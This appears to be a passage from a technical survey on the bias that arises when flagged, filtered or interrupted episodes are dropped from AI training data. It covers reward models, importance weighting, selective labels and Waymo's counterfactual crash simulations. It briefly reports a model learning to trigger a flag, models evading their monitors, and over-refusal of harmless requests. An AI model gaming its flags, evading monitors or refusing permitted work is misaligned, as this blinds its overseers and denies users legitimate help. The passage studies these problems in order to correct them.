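If a filter drops flagged conversations before anyone compares the answers, the reward model is trained without labels for that kind of conversation. It still scores such conversations, but it has to extrapolate from others.

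Suppose people compare a helpful answer with a refusal for three types of prompt. They prefer the helpful answer for 95% of ordinary questions, 90% of harmless questions with alarming words (such as "How do I kill a frozen program?") and 5% of harmful requests, which also contain alarming words. A simple reward model could represent the advantage of helping over refusing as

score difference = a + b (if the prompt has alarming words) + c (if the request is harmful)

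With all the comparisons, the best fit is a = 2.94, b = −0.75 and c = −5.14, which reproduces all three percentages. If a filter drops every prompt with alarming words, the remaining data still determine a but contain no information about b or c. If both stay at zero, the reward model will favour helping with harmful requests as strongly as with ordinary questions.

The developer notices this and adds comparisons for clearly harmful requests, with refusals preferred 95% of the time. These fix the sum of b and c at −5.89, but not how much of it comes from the alarming words and how much from the harm. If training splits it equally, the model predicts that people have no preference between help and refusal on the harmless questions:

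| Comparisons used for training | Ordinary questions | Harmless questions with alarming words | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 90% | 5% |
| None with alarming words | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Clearly harmful requests added back | 95% | 50% | 5% |

Each cell gives the predicted share of people who prefer the helpful answer. In the last row, the middle figure could be anything from 5% to 95% without changing the fit to the data. If it falls below 50%, reinforcement learning will teach the chatbot to refuse harmless questions. About 50 comparisons on harmless questions with alarming words would be enough to estimate it to within about 8 percentage points, but more comparisons of the other two types would not help.

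Filtering the answers can cause a similar problem. If a developer drops every pair in which one answer is unsafe, the reward model is trained only on comparisons between safe answers and never learns that people preferred the safe answer to the unsafe one.

A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already have learned that killing a program is harmless. It can therefore extrapolate much better than the one in the example, but how well it does so depends on what text the pretraining filter kept. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity classifier on a language model's internal activity. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the model's training text went through their strictest filter.

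Rathi and Radford found that pretraining filters can lead to over-refusal. They fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions. By contrast, the model pretrained with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests.

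Rathi and Radford think the second model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That ability would not be enough to answer safe medical questions while refusing dangerous ones. Consistent with this, their filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Maini and colleagues' models, which had seen many examples of refusals, also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. All these experiments changed the pretraining data, so they are only indirect evidence about missing comparisons.

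Developers may still have good reason to discard some conversations. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filters on conversations used to fine-tune GPT-4.1. Without a filter, fine-tuning raised a measure of misaligned behaviour by 0.13. A filter guided by predictions of which content would cause misalignment limited the increase to 0.09, while discarding half of the conversations at random led to an increase of 0.21. The benefit therefore came from the choice of conversations to remove rather than from training on less data.

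### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by leading AI companies about filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None of the statements gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, by what method or how well the filtering had worked. A year later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* noted that the reports published with models still often omitted the amount of data filtered.

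*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists duplicates, sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and several types of personal data as targets of its pretraining filters. Its description of these filters includes no thresholds, error rates or amounts, so readers cannot estimate what else the filters removed. OpenAI's 2022 post on DALL·E 2 disclosed more, including the share of images removed and the effect on how often the words "woman" and "man" appeared.

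These disclosures concern pretraining data and do not show what happens when a safety classifier flags a user's conversation with a chatbot. A developer could exclude the conversation from all training, use it only to improve the classifier, or write a similar prompt without personal details and have people compare answers to it. Excluding the conversation can create the gap in the worked example, which new comparisons would fill. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the developer excluded, on which topics and in which languages, and whether it collected replacement comparisons.

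Dodge and colleagues could recover the pages missing from C4 and audit the dataset because its creators had published the scripts for building it. Companies have good reasons not to publish private conversations, but they could publish these counts.

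## Measuring the bias and correcting it by reweighting

A company's own audit starts with the same counts that outsiders would need from it. A developer that knows which episodes it discarded can estimate how much the episodes it kept differ from the full set. It can sometimes correct the difference by giving some of the kept episodes more weight.

### What to record and compare

The log should hold the full record of every episode that starts, up to its end or interruption, along with any flag, its reason and its time. The reason distinguishes a server crash from a near-collision, and the time shows which steps came before the intervention. The log should also store the monitor's version and the probability the policy gave each action, since both are hard to reconstruct after an update.

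The developer can then compute discard rates by task type and difficulty. If one task in six is hard, an overall rate of 10% could mean 10% everywhere, or 2% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found signs of this kind of skew in asynchronous training, where systems discard runs that have become too old. When they ranked runs by age and rejected the oldest, reward late in training was higher than in a synchronous system. But in their main mathematics comparison, the model trained this way averaged 39.2% on six tests, against 41.1% for the synchronous one. In a separate measurement, questions the model answered less accurately tended to have older runs. They suggest that the higher reward came partly from easier training data.

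They then changed the filter to allow a long generation time if the updated model still gave similar probabilities to the text already written. This raised the test average to 41.3%. The evidence for skew is only suggestive, because old runs can also harm training directly and because the simple age filter did slightly better than synchronous training on a second set of tasks.

A developer who can measure the same quantity on the surviving episodes and on all episodes can compare the two directly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, did this for the common practice in research on model reasoning of studying only the problems a model answered correctly. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to GLM-5.3, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the new answer reflected the change. It did for 50.7% of all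 problems and 58.1% of those the model had originally answered correctly. The gap of 7.4 percentage points follows the covariance formula given earlier for Armstrong's example.

Some effects of discarding appear only in flagged situations, which may be rare in an ordinary test set. A developer can therefore hold back some flagged episodes as a separate test. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* includes such a test, in which a model generates the futures that would follow from two candidate paths. In the real-world data, the model passes if those futures favour the path the human safety operator drove. A test of this kind should also include uneventful scenes, because a model that always predicts a crash would do well on the flagged ones.

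Training a second model with the discarded episodes restored is the most informative check and the most expensive. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data, specifies that such a comparison must use the same raw material, starting model, training recipe and final test. It also proposes reporting the gain per thousand training runs, because a filter that improves the quality of the data may still remove too much of it. It leaves the comparison itself for future work.

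A third model, trained after discarding the same number of episodes at random, would separate the effect of having less data from the effect of which episodes were discarded. The comparison may also need to be repeated during training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that masking overlong answers helped at a tight length limit and hurt at the loosest one.

### When the discard rate rises

When the discard rate rises, the success rate among the remaining runs can improve even though the model completes fewer tasks. This happened in one version of the experiment in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. A developer should therefore also chart successes as a share of all runs.

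The discard rate can rise for several reasons. The model may have learned to trigger the flag, as Cursor's Composer did with broken calls, or it may be getting into more dangerous situations. The monitor may also have become less accurate as the model's behaviour changed. Each of these leaves less data for training and weakens coverage, so a developer should find the cause before continuing.

Masking can itself also raise the rate of overlong answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, varied the share of eligible overlong answers that it masked. Masking a larger share made answers lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit, where more would run over. Masking 30% had almost as much effect on growth as masking all of them. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then fell.

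The discard rate can stay steady while the content being discarded changes. In *Part I*, a growing share of the overlong answers were text that repeated endlessly, so a mask that at first removed unfinished reasoning increasingly removed loops. A developer would notice this shift only by logging the reason for each discard. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to evade its monitor triggers fewer flags too.

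### Weighting the survivors

The standard correction is inverse-probability weighting, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published for surveys in 1952. Let k be the chance that the developer keeps an episode with a given record. If each surviving episode counts 1/k times, an episode with reward R contributes R/k with probability k and nothing otherwise. Its expected contribution is

k × (R / k) = R

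which is what it would have contributed if nobody had discarded anything. Adding up the contributions and dividing by the number of episodes that started therefore gives an unbiased average. If that number is unknown, the developer can divide by the sum of the weights, which introduces a small error that disappears as the data grow.

In Armstrong's example, action b is worth 1/2, while action a leads half of the time to s3, with reward 0, and half of the time to s4, with reward 2/3. Suppose the agent takes action a 1,000 times and the developer deletes 90% of the episodes that reach s3. That leaves 50 episodes from s3 and 500 from s4:

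- The plain average is 333/550, or 0.61, so action a looks better than b.
- Each remaining s3 episode had a 10% chance of surviving, so it gets a weight of 10. The average is then 333/(500 + 10 × 50), or 0.33, which is correct.

If the developer deletes every s3 episode, k is zero and no s3 episodes remain to reweight. Coverage fails, and the estimate stays at 0.67 whatever weights the s4 episodes get.

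Weights also become unreliable well before that point. If each of 500 s3 episodes has only a 1% chance of surviving, about five remain, each with a weight of 100. There is a 4% chance that at most one remains, in which case the weighted average still favours action a. A developer who logged that 500 episodes reached s3 can avoid this by weighting each remaining episode by 500 divided by the number left. This works as long as at least one remains, because all s3 episodes have the same reward.

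Often a fixed rule discards every flagged episode, such as every episode with a takeover, so k is zero for all of them. A developer short of storage or reviewers can prevent this by keeping a random tenth of the flagged episodes, which sets k to exactly 0.1 for them. When k is unknown, the developer can train a classifier to estimate it from the record, much as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2's images. If the discarded episodes are complete and still on disk, restoring them is better than any weighting.

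In training, the weight multiplies an episode's contribution to the loss. This suits models that predict outcomes or estimate values, which need the true frequencies. It can be counterproductive for imitation, because it also restores unsafe actions to their original share and cancels the improvement that Russo proved.

### Large weights and long episodes

A few heavily weighted episodes can dominate an average. The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give an equally precise estimate:

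effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example with 90% deletion, this is 1,000²/5,500, or about 182, although 550 episodes survived. Many developers therefore limit large weights, a practice called clipping or truncation. *EPIC* (2026) describes it as a trade of controlled bias for lower variance. The table shows that trade for the same 550 episodes:

| Weight on each remaining s3 episode | Estimated value of action a | Effective sample size |
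|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.61 | 550 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 514 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 321 |
| 10 (full correction) | 0.33 | 182 |

The agent chooses b when the limit is 5 but not when it is 2. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026), a method for language models, sets the limit indirectly by raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1, using the largest power that keeps the effective sample size above a target. In this example, a target of half the surviving episodes would allow a weight of about 6 and give an estimate of 0.41.

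An episode's chance of surviving is the product of its chances of getting through each step, so its weight is also a product. In the earlier example of a server with a 1% chance of crashing at each step, a surviving episode gets a weight of about 1.1 if it has 10 steps, 2.7 if it has 100 and 150 if it has 500.

The same growth occurs when weights correct for a change of policy. Suppose the old policy chose equally between two actions at every step, and the new one chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. Each step multiplies an episode's weight by 1.1 or 0.9. The effective sample size of 1,000 episodes is about 370 after 100 steps and about 7 after 500. Armstrong also warned, in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, that this kind of correction has its own problems.

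Language models make thousands of such choices per answer, so developers have looked for alternatives to the full product. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that the standard approach is to weight each token separately. This is more stable but only approximate, because it ignores how likely the new policy was to reach that point in the text. *PipelineRL* (2025) uses truncated weights and treats a low effective sample size as a sign that training may become unstable. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) adjusts the learning rate according to the effective sample size.

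Omitting the weights removes this source of variance, but *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the update then generally targets the average under the old policy. That bias may be small. *Informed Masking* (2026) trained language models that write by filling in hidden tokens, and deliberately hid some tokens more often than others. Correcting for this with weights raised or lowered average accuracy by at most about one point.

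These weights compare the new policy's probabilities with the old one's, so they don't correct for discarding runs that are too old. Some developers change the sampling instead. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that generates several batches of runs before the first update, so that long runs have time to finish. If enough of a long run is recent, the system masks only the outdated beginning and trains on the rest. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a system that can discard some of the short runs that finish first, so in this case discarding reduces a bias.

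### Combining weights with predictions

A developer can also fill the gaps with a model that predicts the outcome of every episode, including the discarded ones. A doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with weights. It starts with the average prediction and then corrects it using the survivors, whose real outcomes are known:

estimate = average over all episodes of [prediction + (weight × (reward − prediction) if the episode survived)]

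Suppose the log records which state each of the 1,000 episodes reached, but has rewards only for the survivors. If the model wrongly predicts 0.1 for s3, the average prediction is 0.383. The 50 surviving s3 episodes each fall short of the prediction by 0.1 and have a weight of 10, which lowers the estimate by 0.05 to the correct 0.333. If the weight is wrongly set to 5 but the predictions are right, the correction is zero and the estimate is still 0.333. With both mistakes, the estimate is 0.358, an error of 0.025.

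The method therefore works if either of its two parts is right, and two moderate errors partly cancel. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the method to statistical work on missing data. Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), mainly to reduce the variance of long products of weights.

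Recent work applies the idea to human preference data. The method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) tolerates errors in either the model of people's preferences or the model of how the answers were generated, but not both. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) confirmed this property in a synthetic test that made each model right or wrong in turn. Neither method can supply the missing comparisons when a content filter has removed every prompt of a given type, because both models would then be guesses.

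### Episodes that an intervention cut short

Medical researchers have long faced a version of the takeover problem, because some patients leave studies before anyone knows how their treatment turned out. James Robins and colleagues developed weights that make the patients remaining at each point in time also stand in for similar patients who have left.

*On Estimation and Cross-validation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2021) explains a variant that fits takeovers closely. To learn how patients would fare under a fixed treatment rule, researchers stop counting each patient when their treatment departs from the rule. The patients who still follow the rule may be healthier or sicker than the rest, so researchers weight the remaining patients to correct for this. A takeover similarly departs from the rule "let the system act".

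Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips, and its developer wants to know how often it would bump into something if nobody intervened:

| Pavement | Trips | Takeovers | Trips without a takeover | Bumps on those trips | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 200 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Quiet | 800 | 80 | 720 | 9 | 1.11 |

The robot bumped into something on 19 of the 820 trips without a takeover, or 2.3%. With the weights, the 10 bumps on crowded pavements count as 20 and the 9 on quiet ones as 10, so the estimate is 30 in 1,000, or 3.0%.

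When takeovers can happen at any moment, the weight grows during the trip. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) gives the general form, which divides one by the chance of remaining observed at each earlier step and multiplies the results. A robot that has passed two crossings without a takeover, each with a 50% chance of one, has a weight of 4 from then on. The developer can still use the part of an interrupted trip before the takeover.

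These weights combine easily with those for a change of policy. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) multiplies the chance of receiving each treatment by the chance of remaining in the study, and uses the inverse as the weight. Coverage is still necessary, and *Q-learning with censored data* (2012), which learns treatment rules from interrupted records, assumes that every patient has some minimum chance of staying under observation until the end. That assumption fails if an operator always takes over near a playground.

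### Flags that depend on something unrecorded

The estimate of 3.0% is correct only if, on each type of pavement, the operator's takeovers were unrelated to what the robot was about to do. But a good operator takes over because a bump looks likely. If the operator saw a child about to run and the log records only "crowded", the trips without a takeover were safer than the interrupted trips they represent, and the true rate is higher than 3.0%.

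Plausible weights can leave most of the bias uncorrected, as Pan and Pan's data show. Problems with fewer arithmetic operations were more likely to survive the filter, so Pan and Pan weighted the surviving problems by number of operations. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. The corrected figure was still about five points too high, which they could not have known without results for the discarded problems.

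Bail decisions pose the same difficulty, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if a judge releases them, and the judge may have noticed things that are missing from the file. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medicine had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the test that settles a diagnosis. Coverage rarely holds either, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because experts decide the clearest cases the same way every time.

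One response is to model the unrecorded factor. James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, has one equation for whether a case enters the sample and another for its outcome. Unrecorded influences on the two are allowed to be correlated, and the model assumes they follow a joint normal distribution. For a single group of otherwise similar episodes, this gives

average among survivors = average among all + ρ × σ × λ

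where ρ is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of outcomes, and λ depends only on the share that survives. With a correlation of 0.5, discarding 10% of episodes makes the survivors look about 0.1 standard deviations better than the whole group, and discarding half makes them look 0.4 better.

The surviving episodes alone provide little information about ρ, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. It is more trustworthy if the data include a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. If a company assigns operators to trips at random, how readily each operator takes over could be such a variable.

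Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, apply similar ideas to offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset. They study episodes that break off partway, keeping the steps recorded before the break. They prove that ordinary value estimates still converge to the right answer if the chance of breaking off depends only on what the log already contains. If it also depends on the unseen next state or reward, the estimates can be biased, and it is impossible to tell from the log alone which case applies.

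Their correction weights each step by one over the chance of seeing what followed. To estimate that chance, they need a "shadow variable", which is related to the missing outcome but does not separately affect whether the episode breaks off. For a self-driving car, a radar reading that the safety driver cannot see might qualify.

They tested this on simulated datasets in which high rewards made an episode more likely to be interrupted. With 1,000 episodes per dataset, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.61 on average and the weighted one by 0.02. The uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 82% of the time, down from 90% with 500 episodes, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. The weighted intervals contained it 94% of the time.

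Wang and colleagues also removed parts of 4,490 complete records of patients with sepsis. One learned treatment policy had an estimated value of 2.16 on the complete records, 1.44 on the incomplete ones and 2.23 after weighting. In both tests, the researchers had created the dropout themselves and knew which variable to use. On the full patient data, where the real reasons for early discharge are uncertain, weighting raised the estimates by 0.11 or less, well within their margins of error.

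### Worst-case bounds

A developer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still calculate the range of possible answers. In the robot example, nobody knows how the 180 trips with takeovers would have ended. If none would have ended in a bump, the bump rate is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. If all of them would have, it is 199 in 1,000, or 19.9%. The width of this range, 18 percentage points, equals the share of trips with a takeover, so recording more trips of the same kind would not narrow it.

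*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range of possible values when decision makers may have seen more than the record shows. It reports a single estimate only if the recorded information explains which cases were selected and every type of case had some chance of selection.

Modest assumptions can narrow the range. If the interrupted trips were at least as risky as other trips on the same type of pavement, the weighted estimate of 3.0% becomes the lower limit. If reviewers watch the videos and agree that 60 of the takeovers were clearly unnecessary, the upper limit falls to 139 in 1,000, or 13.9%. The range is also narrower when operators are more tolerant, because they interrupt fewer trips and so leave fewer outcomes unknown. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this fact to evaluate bail decisions, starting with the cases of the most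 lenient judges, for whom the most outcomes are known.

Bounds can also prevent a wrong conclusion about an update. Suppose a new version of the robot needs only 50 takeovers in 1,000 trips but bumps into something on 25 of the others. Among trips without a takeover, the bump rate has risen from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the update looks slightly harmful. But across all trips, the new version's possible range is 2.5% to 7.5%, which lies within the old version's range of 1.9% to 19.9%. The new version's rate could therefore be far lower than the old one's or nearly four times as high, and telling which requires evidence about what would have happened without the takeovers.

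## Simulating what would have happened without the intervention

When someone takes over from a self-driving car, we don't observe whether the car would have crashed. Counterfactual simulation estimates this for each episode. The developer recreates the scene in a simulator, leaves out the takeover and lets the system continue. In the delivery-robot example, this would give an estimated outcome for each of the 180 interrupted trips. If the simulated robot bumps into something on 30 of them, the estimated bump rate is 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%, instead of a range from 1.9% to 19.9%. But if the simulation misses a third of the bumps that would really have happened, the true rate is 6.4%.

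### Replaying one takeover

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second when a cyclist swerves into its lane 20 metres ahead, riding in the same direction at 4 metres per second. The safety driver immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the gap never falls below 14.7 metres. A replay would go as follows:

1. The developer takes the positions and speeds of the car and the cyclist from the log, as they were just before the takeover, and deletes the driver's braking.
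2. The car's own software runs on from that point, using the recorded sensor data. Suppose it starts to brake two seconds after the swerve, as hard as the driver did.
3. The developer checks for contact, with the cyclist still on the recorded path. In two seconds the car closes 16 of the 20 metres, and it needs another 5.3 metres to slow to the cyclist's speed. It therefore hits the cyclist after 2.7 seconds, at a relative speed of 4 metres per second.
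4. The developer then asks whether the cyclist would really have stayed on that path. In the log, the car behind was already braking. A cyclist who heard it getting closer might have moved back to the edge of the road, and doing so within 2.7 seconds would have prevented the contact.
5. The developer labels the episode as a contact or a safe ending. If 70% of cyclists would have stayed in the lane too long, the label could also be a 0.7 chance of contact.

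A value learner can use this label in place of the missing reward. In imitation learning, the label can help separate takeovers that prevented a crash from those where the car's own plan was fine.

### Waymo's simulated contacts

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, used this method to measure safety. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles without an operator, up to September 2020. The count includes every contact, however slight, even a pedestrian walking into a parked car. There were 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. The operators had probably prevented 27 of the simulated contacts, and the other two were real contacts that would have been more severe without the operator.

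Waymo's simulations first kept other road users on their recorded paths. If the simulated car overlapped with one of them, Waymo replaced that person's recorded path with one from a model of human collision avoidance. Schwall and colleagues explain why with the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and drives on, so the driver behind never needs to brake. If the simulation keeps that driver's recorded path, it may show them hitting the slowing Waymo, although a real driver would probably have slowed too.

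The simulated contacts were of very different types from the actual ones:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hits the Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Rear-end collisions make up 78% of the actual contacts but only 34% of actual and simulated contacts combined, while the share of crossing and turning collisions rises from 6% to 32%. A likely reason is that an operator can brake for a car that pulls out ahead but can do little about one that hits the Waymo from behind, as happened in all 14 actual rear-end collisions. A developer who looked only at actual contacts would conclude that junctions were much safer for the system than they were. The simulated contacts also include five of the eight most severe events, in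 which an airbag went off or probably would have.

Small errors in the simulation could change these counts a lot. Schwall and colleagues found no contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, which implies over 27,000 disengagements, most for routine reasons. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact in one of every 1,000 disengagements, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found.

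The assumed reactions matter just as much. In the head-on collision, a car was driving on the wrong side of the road at night. In the replay, the Waymo stops and the other car hits it at 29 miles per hour, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or very tired and would not react. Schwall and colleagues used models that always give the same response to the same situation, and they suggest that probabilistic models could be better. They describe their results as informative but not definitive.

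Waymo used the software version that was in the car at the time, because its engineers had already used these disengagements to improve newer versions. It also added each disengagement to a library of scenarios for testing future software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving alone is enough to decide whether a system is ready.

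### Training on simulated mistakes

Two years earlier, Waymo researchers had trained a driving policy on simulated mistakes (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018, *ChauffeurNet*). They started with about 60 days of expert driving, which contained no collisions. They moved the car up to half a metre off its recorded path in each direction, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back. These examples got a tenth of the normal weight so that the policy would not learn to swerve. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers added penalties to teach the policy to avoid both.

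The researchers then compared versions of the policy in sets of 20 simulated scenarios. When the car started off course, a policy trained only on the original driving never recovered. Adding the altered paths let it recover in half of the scenarios, and the full method let it recover in all of them. Passing a parked car was harder. The full method hit the parked car in 10% of scenarios, while every other version hit it about half the time. The full method also ignored the expert's path in a random half of the training examples, which gave the penalties more influence.

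The policy trained only on the original driving predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final version did, but drove much worse. A developer who tested policies only on recordings of good driving would have chosen the wrong one.

Takeover logs show the mistakes a system really makes, unlike ChauffeurNet's random ones. The developer still has to work out what the car should have done instead, and simulation can check the answer. *RoG-DAgger* used a software expert to produce a plan for each state shortly before a simulated collision, then simulated the plan. Another collision was predicted for 43.2% of the plans from the last 20 frames before the takeover and 29.6% of those from the last 40, but only 0.47% of those from states after the takeover. Without this check, the training data would therefore have included many plans that led to predicted collisions.

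*CounterPlay* (2026) rewinds failed simulated drives to an earlier point, tries other driving styles from there, and trains the policy only on the attempts that succeed. In most of the failures, cars kept giving way until time ran out. With the same amount of simulated driving, the method scored higher than other ways of improving the policy.

Companies have also started training policies in simulators built or learned from real drives. According to *Improving While Deployed*, a method called World Engine generates dangerous interactions from a fleet's logs, and its developers report better driving in road tests. *X-World 1.6* (2026) starts each replay some time before the event of interest, so the policy has time to detect it and respond. Internal testers saw improvements on the road after the policy was trained in this system, but the report gives no figures. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0*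 (2026) reports safer driving in simulated scenes after similar training.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released driving model to a new car using 13.2 km of recorded city driving, part of which they held back for testing. The released model completed 82.2% of its drives in a learned video simulator. Standard further training raised its score on recorded scenes, but in the simulator its success rate fell to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The training had scored each planned path as a whole, but the car follows only the first part before it plans again, so small errors in speed could build up.

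Zhu and colleagues corrected this by simulating the repeated planning. They updated the car's own position and speed after each plan but kept the recorded camera images, which remain roughly right for a few seconds. Together with a reward for changing speed as human drivers do, this raised the success rate to 95.2%. It worked about as well as generating new video for every attempt and used a nineteenth of the resources. The data were ordinary human driving without takeovers, so the gain from replaying takeovers could be quite different. Other road users also could not react to the car during training, because the images showed only what they did in the recording.

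### Recombining recorded scenes

A developer can create new examples without simulating any movement. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) uses the fact that objects far apart usually do not affect each other from one moment to the next. If a van and a cyclist are at opposite ends of a street, a developer can combine the van's movement from one recording with the cyclist's from another. Combining n recordings of m independent parts gives nᵐ scenes, so 100 recordings of three parts give a million. After each swap, the paper's method, CoDA, checks that the parts are still independent and rejects the new scene if they are not.

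CoDA was tested on a version of the video game Pong in which an agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded steps. With 25,000 steps, the agent's success rate was 13%. Adding an equal amount of data from a learned simulator raised it to 19%, and adding recombined data raised it to 44%. The advantage shrank as the amount of real data grew. With 250,000 steps, the best mixture of real and recombined data raised success from 78% to 88%.

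CoDA is less useful for takeovers because it can only swap parts that do not interact. It could place a recorded near-collision among different background traffic, but it could not show what would have happened between the car and the cyclist. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their method introduces its own selection bias, since the enlarged dataset contains too many scenes in which nothing interacts.

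### Keeping the same luck

A replay should change the car's action but keep the chance events that occurred. A structural causal model makes this possible by separating chance from everything else:

next state = f(current state, action, chance event)

With a structural causal model, the developer infers the chance events from the log, replaces the action and applies the same function f again. In the earlier cyclist example, the cyclist swerved in 20% of approaches. If a developer reruns an interrupted approach from before the swerve, an ordinary simulator draws a new chance event and leaves out the swerve 80% of the time, while a structural causal model keeps the swerve because it reuses the chance event inferred from the log.

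Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that if the model is correct, such replays give the same result on average as fresh simulations. Replays are better when the model of chance events is poor, because the logs supply realistic ones. But the proof assumes the logs are a fair sample. Replaying all 1,000 approaches with late braking gives a swerve in 20% of them, while replaying only the 910 that the safety driver did not interrupt gives a swerve in 12%. A developer who has deleted the flagged logs will therefore still underestimate the danger.

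Buesing and colleagues tested the idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. They hid 90% of the grid at each step, so the layout was the main unknown. Layouts that a model invented from scratch were often impossible to solve. Inferring the layouts from logged games made estimates of an agent's performance more accurate, and the error shrank as the model used more of each game. Agents that trained on the inferred layouts also did better. But the researchers supplied the exact rules of the game and trained their model on examples with the true layouts, and a car company has no equivalent of either for traffic.

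Learned video simulators often fail to keep the logged events. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of them, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases in the CARLA driving simulator. In some cases, a car came out of a side street, and the models had to show what the camera would have seen if the driver had accelerated or braked. CARLA can rerun the same scene with a different action, so the correct answer was known. The researchers scored each video from 0 (it looked like a run in which the event never happened) to 1 (it matched the correct rerun).

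Given only the video from before the event, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31, so both tended to leave the event out. When Zhang and colleagues also used the rest of the recording, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. They turned it into a three-dimensional scene, viewed it from the car's new position and let the model fill in the gaps. Each prediction covered one second, and the other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test did not include their reactions to the car.

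### When one log has several answers

Knowing exactly how often each action leads to a collision may not be enough to determine what would have happened in a particular episode. Suppose that in some situation, hard braking leads to a collision 10% of the time, because the car behind fails to stop, and driving on leads to one 20% of the time. A safety driver brakes hard, and there is no collision. The developer wants to know how likely a collision would have been if the car had driven on.

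Out of 100 such situations, 10 would end in contact with hard braking and 20 would without it. Braking therefore ends safely in 90. If every situation that ends in contact with braking would also do so without it, 10 of those 90 would have ended in contact without braking, or 11%. If no situation ends in contact both ways, 20 of the 90 would have, or 22%. Both causal models predict the same failure rate for each action, so more data on those rates cannot show which model is right.

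Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the answers can also be strange when there are more than two possible outcomes. In their example, a new action leaves the chance of one outcome at 25% and lowers the chance of another from 30% to 25%. A valid causal model can still imply that an episode with the first outcome would have had the second under the new action. They rule this out by assuming that an outcome can change only to one whose probability has risen relative to that of the original outcome. This assumption is plausible but can't be tested with data.

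They also show how a replay can go wrong when the log lacks important information. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and hid blood sugar and diabetes from the learned model. A new treatment policy looked better than the doctors' in the replays and with two other estimation methods, but it was worse. The replays still helped find the problem. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the replays, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A team reviewing takeovers could similarly start with the episodes in which the replay differs most from the safety driver's judgment.

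### Simulators that have seen few crashes

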